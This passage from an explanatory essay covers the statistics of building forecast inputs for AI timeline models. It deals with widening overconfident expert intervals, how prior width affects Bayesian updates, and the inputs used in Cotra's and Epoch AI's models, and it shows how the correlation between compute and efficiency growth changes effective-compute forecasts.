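A 50% hit rate corresponds to 0.67 standard deviations, so the multiplier is 1.9. Multiplying the width of Ana's 80% interval in OOM by 1.9 changes it from 2x to 8x into 1.1x to 15x and leaves the median at 4x.

An expert's hit rate is hard to estimate from a short record. If five of her ten past intervals contained the truth, a 95% confidence interval for her long-run hit rate runs from 19% to 81%, and the multiplier could be from about 1 to more than 5. With 50 hits in 100 independent questions, the multiplier would be between 1.5 and 2.5. No AI forecaster seems to have 100 independent results on growth in compute, so the modeller would have to use hit rates from other questions or other people. He could start with a moderate multiplier based on the whole panel and move towards each expert's own figure as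 her record grows.

The correction also works only if her medians are about right. It can't fix a forecast like the one the professionals made on Metaculus for 2025, which started from too low a level.

The pooled spread depends on whether the modeller widens the intervals before or after pooling. Suppose the three experts each have a standard deviation of 0.10 OOM and need a multiplier of 1.9. If he widens each distribution to 0.19 and then averages the probabilities, the pooled standard deviation is 0.31. If he pools first and then applies the multiplier, it is 0.50, because the multiplier also stretches the disagreement between the experts, though it was only meant to correct each expert's own interval. He could instead measure how often the panel's past pooled intervals contained the truth, and use that hit rate to widen new ones.

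### What the width does to new data

The width of a prior determines how far a new measurement can move it. For bell curves, the updated growth rate is a weighted average, and each weight is one divided by the square of the standard deviation:

updated rate = (prior weight × prior mean + data weight × measurement) ÷ (prior weight + data weight)

Suppose the prior for growth is 0.30 ± 0.05 OOM a year, and a new study measures 0.65 ± 0.10, where both margins are standard deviations. The prior has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05² = 400, and the study has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.10² = 100. The combined estimate is (400 × 0.30 + 100 × 0.65) ÷ 500 = 0.37 OOM a year.

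If the prior is 0.30 ± 0.20 instead, its weight falls to 25 and the result is 0.58.

| Prior (OOM a year) | Updated rate | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.37 ± 0.04 | 2.3x | 71-fold |
| 0.30 ± 0.20 | 0.58 ± 0.09 | 3.8x | 790-fold |

Both rows use the same expert best guess and the same study. If the experts' real uncertainty was 0.20 but a badly worded question produced an estimate of 0.05, the wording cut the five-year forecast by a factor of 11.

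The narrow prior also makes the result implausibly confident. The updated standard deviation of 0.04 is smaller than the prior's or the study's, even though the two contradict each other. Before accepting the result, the modeller should check how surprising the study was. Given the narrow prior, measurements should typically differ from 0.30 by about √(0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.11. This one differs by 0.35, which is 3.1 times as much. A gap at least that large would occur by chance in only about one in 600 studies, so either the prior or the study is probably wrong. With the wide prior, the gap is only 1.6 times the expected size.

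A prior made by averaging probabilities can adapt better to new data if the modeller keeps the individual distributions instead of fitting a single curve to them. A measurement of 0.65 ± 0.10 would change the weights of the experts with medians of 2x, 4x and 8x from a third each to 4%, 79% and 17%. This would partly replace Cooke's test questions, because it weights experts by how well they predicted the quantity the modeller cares about.

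### Inputs in published models

Cotra's 2020 model used point estimates for growth. Hadshar notes, for example, that it used a single doubling time for spending. The uncertainty in the model's dates came from how much compute transformative AI would need, not from how fast compute and efficiency would grow. For efficiency, Cotra lengthened published halving times because the underlying studies covered narrow tasks that researchers could optimise directly. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment, and that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

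Epoch AI's 2023 model instead draws a value for each input from a distribution, calculates when effective compute will reach the required level, and repeats this many times. Most of the inputs are 80% intervals. These are the main ones for efficiency and spending, with the two staff polls converted from the distributions in the model's appendix:

| Input | 80% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth in computer vision | 0.24–0.78 OOM a year | Published estimate |
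| Multiplier from computer vision to transformative AI | 0.36–1.24 | Staff poll |
| Largest possible efficiency gain | 2.2–12 OOM | Staff poll |
| Largest share of world output spent on one training run | 0.014%–1.46% | Tentative guess |

The multiplier's median of 0.66 lowers annual efficiency growth from the published central rate of 2.5x (0.4 OOM) to 1.8x. Over ten years, that reduces the total gain from 10,000-fold to about 450-fold, so the opinions of a few staff members can affect the result more than the published measurement does.

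At first, the estimate of efficiency growth also came from a staff poll, with an 80% interval of 0.35 to 0.75 OOM a year. Epoch AI replaced that interval in July 2023 with 0.21 to 0.65, based on the research on computer vision, and later that year with the wider interval in the table.

Even published inputs can be ambiguous about units. The post describing the model says that spending will increase by "between 146% and 246% per year", which, read literally, means annual growth of 2.5x to 3.5x. But the post gives the historical range as 25.9% to 151.3%, so the figures are probably growth factors of 1.46x to 2.46x. Over five years, the midpoints of the two readings compound to about 230-fold and 29-fold growth. The appendix doesn't show which reading is right because it still uses an older range.

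The 2022 tournament's inputs, which delay the model's median date by 16 to 29 years, also lower its probabilities, as Hadshar found:

| Source of the inputs | Median date of transformative AI | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2070 | Forecasters' own estimate for 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2036 | 70% | 76% | – |
| Experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 16% |
| Superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 3.75% |

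The last column shows forecasters' direct estimates of the chance of transformative AI, defined as world output in some year exceeding its previous record by more than 15%. The model's output with the superforecasters' inputs was 14 times their direct estimate. They may have doubted that enough compute would produce such economic growth, or they may never have considered what the growth rates they gave implied. Either way, a model's output isn't people's own forecast just because it uses their growth rates.

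Hadshar's ranges leave out the disagreement between forecasters. Pooling the forecasters' distributions would have included it, making both very early and very late dates more likely. The median would probably have changed less, because the forecasters' central growth rates were so low.

Epoch AI has since revised its inputs and other parts of the model, and the median date is now 2029. It presents this date as an extrapolation of trends, not as its overall view.

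### Compute and efficiency together

Epoch AI's simulation draws growth in spending and growth in efficiency independently, so a run with very fast spending growth is no more likely to have fast efficiency growth. The real growth rates are unlikely to be independent. If better methods come from experiments that need compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, the two will tend to rise and fall together. They could also move in opposite directions. One team in the 2022 tournament argued that efficiency would become more important as the supply of compute began to limit AI models, in which case a compute shortage would speed up efficiency growth.

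If r is the correlation between the two rates in OOM, the standard deviation of growth in effective compute is

√(compute SD² + efficiency SD² + 2 × r × compute SD × efficiency SD)

Suppose compute grows 0.60 ± 0.20 OOM a year and efficiency 0.40 ± 0.30. Effective compute then has median growth of 1.00 OOM, or 10x a year, whatever the correlation:

| Correlation | Standard deviation (OOM a year) | 80% interval per year | Upper end over five years |
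|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 4.6x–22x | 5 million-fold |
| 0 | 0.36 | 3.5x–29x | 20 million-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 2.8x–36x | 62 million-fold |

An elicitor can estimate the correlation the same way he would for two future levels of compute, by asking Ana what her median for efficiency would be if compute grew at her 90th percentile. With the numbers above and a correlation of 0.5, her median should rise by 0.5 × 1.28 × 0.30 = 0.19 OOM, from 2.5x to 3.9x a year. He should also ask about her 10th percentile, because a shortage of compute might slow efficiency growth more than an abundance would speed it up.

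Experts who find this awkward could instead estimate the chance that efficiency growth will exceed their median if compute growth exceeds its median. An answer of 50% means no correlation, and 67% means a correlation of 0.5.

Another way is to describe a few scenarios. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked economists and other groups how likely each scenario was and what would happen to the economy in each. Asking both questions separated disagreement about how fast AI will progress from disagreement about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. The second explained most of the experts' disagreement about long-run economic outcomes.

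The same design would work for effective compute. Suppose Ana thinks compute has a 25% chance of growing 2x a year, a 50% chance of growing 4x and a 25% chance of growing 8x, and expects efficiency to grow 2x, 3x and 4x in those scenarios. Effective compute then has a 25% chance of growing 32x a year. If the elicitor had asked about the two rates separately and treated them as independent, he would have put that chance at only 6%. He can also check her answers for consistency. Her efficiency estimates average 0.46 OOM a year across the scenarios, or 2.9x, so if she had earlier given an overall estimate of 5x, she needs to revise at least one of her answers.

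Pooling can introduce the same error even if every expert considers the two rates independent. Suppose three experts expect compute growth of 2x, 4x and 8x, and each expects efficiency to grow as fast as compute. Each forecast has a standard deviation of 0.10 OOM. If the modeller pools the compute and efficiency forecasts separately and draws from each pool at random, many draws combine one expert's compute growth with another's efficiency growth, and the standard deviation for effective compute is 0.38 OOM. If he picks an expert at random for each draw and takes both rates from her, the standard deviation is 0.51 OOM, because experts who expect faster compute growth also expect faster efficiency growth. He can do this only if the survey kept each expert's answers together.
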